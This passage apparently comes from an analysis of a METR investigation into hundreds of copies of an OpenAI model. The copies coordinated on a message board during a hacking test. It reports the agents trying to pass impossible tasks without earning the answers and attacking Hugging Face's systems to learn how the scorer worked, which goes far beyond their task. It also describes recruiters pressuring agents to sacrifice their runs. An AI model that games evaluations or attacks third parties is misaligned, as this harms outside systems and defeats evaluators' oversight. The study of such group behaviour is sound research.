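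Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specific weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks therefore shared the aim of getting a passing score anyway. Within hours they had a way to produce the right answers, but they had concluded from a paper about the test that a scorer would study their transcripts and reject answers they had not earned.

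Hundreds of agents worked for days to get around a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up. Without that check, they could have passed by handing in the answers. One would expect this shared mistake from copies of a model that had read the same paper and drawn the same conclusion from it. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to learn there how the scorer worked.

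Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agent that founded the board was running out of time, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer began handing out work, and during its active periods it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that came directly or indirectly from the newcomer.

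The agents also invented roles and procedures. They named owners for shared resources and used the words "hold" and "veto" to stop one another from acting. In one case an owner stopped responding while its team needed a replacement file. A colleague looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, heard no veto and supplied the file. The owner later returned, thanked the colleague for taking over and promised to hold back its own changes. When the list of messages became too long to read comfortably, agents set up personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, the agents began to sign important messages so that others could check who had sent them.

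Some of the coordination failed. One agent allowed about forty seconds for a veto and then went ahead. Others duplicated work, overwrote one another's files or acted on a signature without checking it. METR also warns that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

### Persuasion, sacrifice and refusal

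The agents could learn some things only from experiments that might end the run of the agent that tried them. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little time left and asked them to volunteer. One volunteer promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it that its score was already lost, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. It decided to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it did. Another agent had a large budget left and hesitated until others urged it on, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

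Its reasoning makes sense if it gave even slight weight to the other agents' success. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by 1 percentage point each. If it values another agent's success a tenth as much as its own, it gives up its own chance, worth 0.05, and gains 0.1 × 300 × 0.01 = 0.3. Agents with more to lose were more careful. One agent was the first to propose a certain kind of experiment and prepared to run it, but decided that the danger to its own task was too great and withdrew minutes before it finished.

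METR noticed no free riding among the agents, although Holmström's model predicts it for ten partners who share an income. It also noticed very few explicit trades. Agents posted discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and many wrote that they wanted to help their peers. Training may explain some of this. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain situations, but METR did not investigate this explanation.

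Agents needed little pressure to join the attack. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for some time, more than 90 per cent joined, some perhaps only briefly. METR's AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and tagged each with every motive they detected. They tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, but only 25 as directly assigned and 21 as wanting to help the others. Most agents seem to have joined because they expected to find something useful.

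Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One called it malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided a step that could have damaged Hugging Face's systems but carried on with the rest. A third wanted to email a real researcher to ask for access to some data, but worried that this would be manipulative, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. The agents dropped the idea on ethical grounds. Agents could object through the board when someone asked for objections, but refusals by single agents barely slowed the attack.

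### Whether the agents became one agent

An observer can predict much of what happened on the board by treating the group as a single agent with a goal. If she assumes that the group wanted to get its members past the scorer, she can expect it to try several methods at once, move its effort to the most promising one and risk the members with the least to lose. Unlike the strangers who formed a human chain on the beach, the group kept making new plans.

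However, agents that share an aim can behave alike without forming a single agent. Copies of one model with similar tasks will often do the same thing for the same reason, like shoppers who all open their umbrellas when it rains. About 95 per cent of the participants were copies of one internal OpenAI model. Each agent saw the same promising news and few were following orders, so the rush to join the attack could largely have been separate agents reacting in the same way.

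The sacrifices are better evidence, because an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to run an experiment whose result it would never see. Handing notes to a successor and waiting for an absent owner also make more sense as parts of a common project than as individual attempts to pass. By the behavioural definition, the board seems to have been a loosely organised composite agent with a narrow goal for a few days. It showed little sign of having values beyond that goal. If the board had found a way past the scorer, most of its members would presumably have handed in their answers and stopped.

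This bears on Hammond and his co-authors' worry about new goals. No prompt mentioned Hugging Face or asked an agent to help strangers with their tasks. The attack was still a means to passing the test, which OpenAI had asked each agent to do. But agents that had started with the goal of passing their own task came to work so that others could pass, and some gave up their runs to do so. The group's goal was new in this limited sense, although it grew out of the members' original goals and perhaps out of their training to cooperate.

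A group agent should also survive a change of members, and events on the board nearly tested this. Early on 12 July, a large share of the board's agents stopped at once, and METR could not establish why. They included all eleven agents that METR's AI analysts had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Work on the attack fell sharply. The next day, other agents took over coordination, returned to an earlier project and introduced the signed messages. The common effort therefore outlasted its leaders. Their loss may not explain the drop in work on the attack, however, because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer and a sensible group might have abandoned it anyway.

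An experiment like the causal test could better separate these explanations. Researchers could tell a few agents that no scorer reads transcripts, then see whether the news spreads and the whole group drops its projects, as a single goal-seeker would, or whether only the agents told directly change course. Nobody outside OpenAI can run this experiment on the same agents, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers can't either, because it has deactivated the internal model and restricted access to it.
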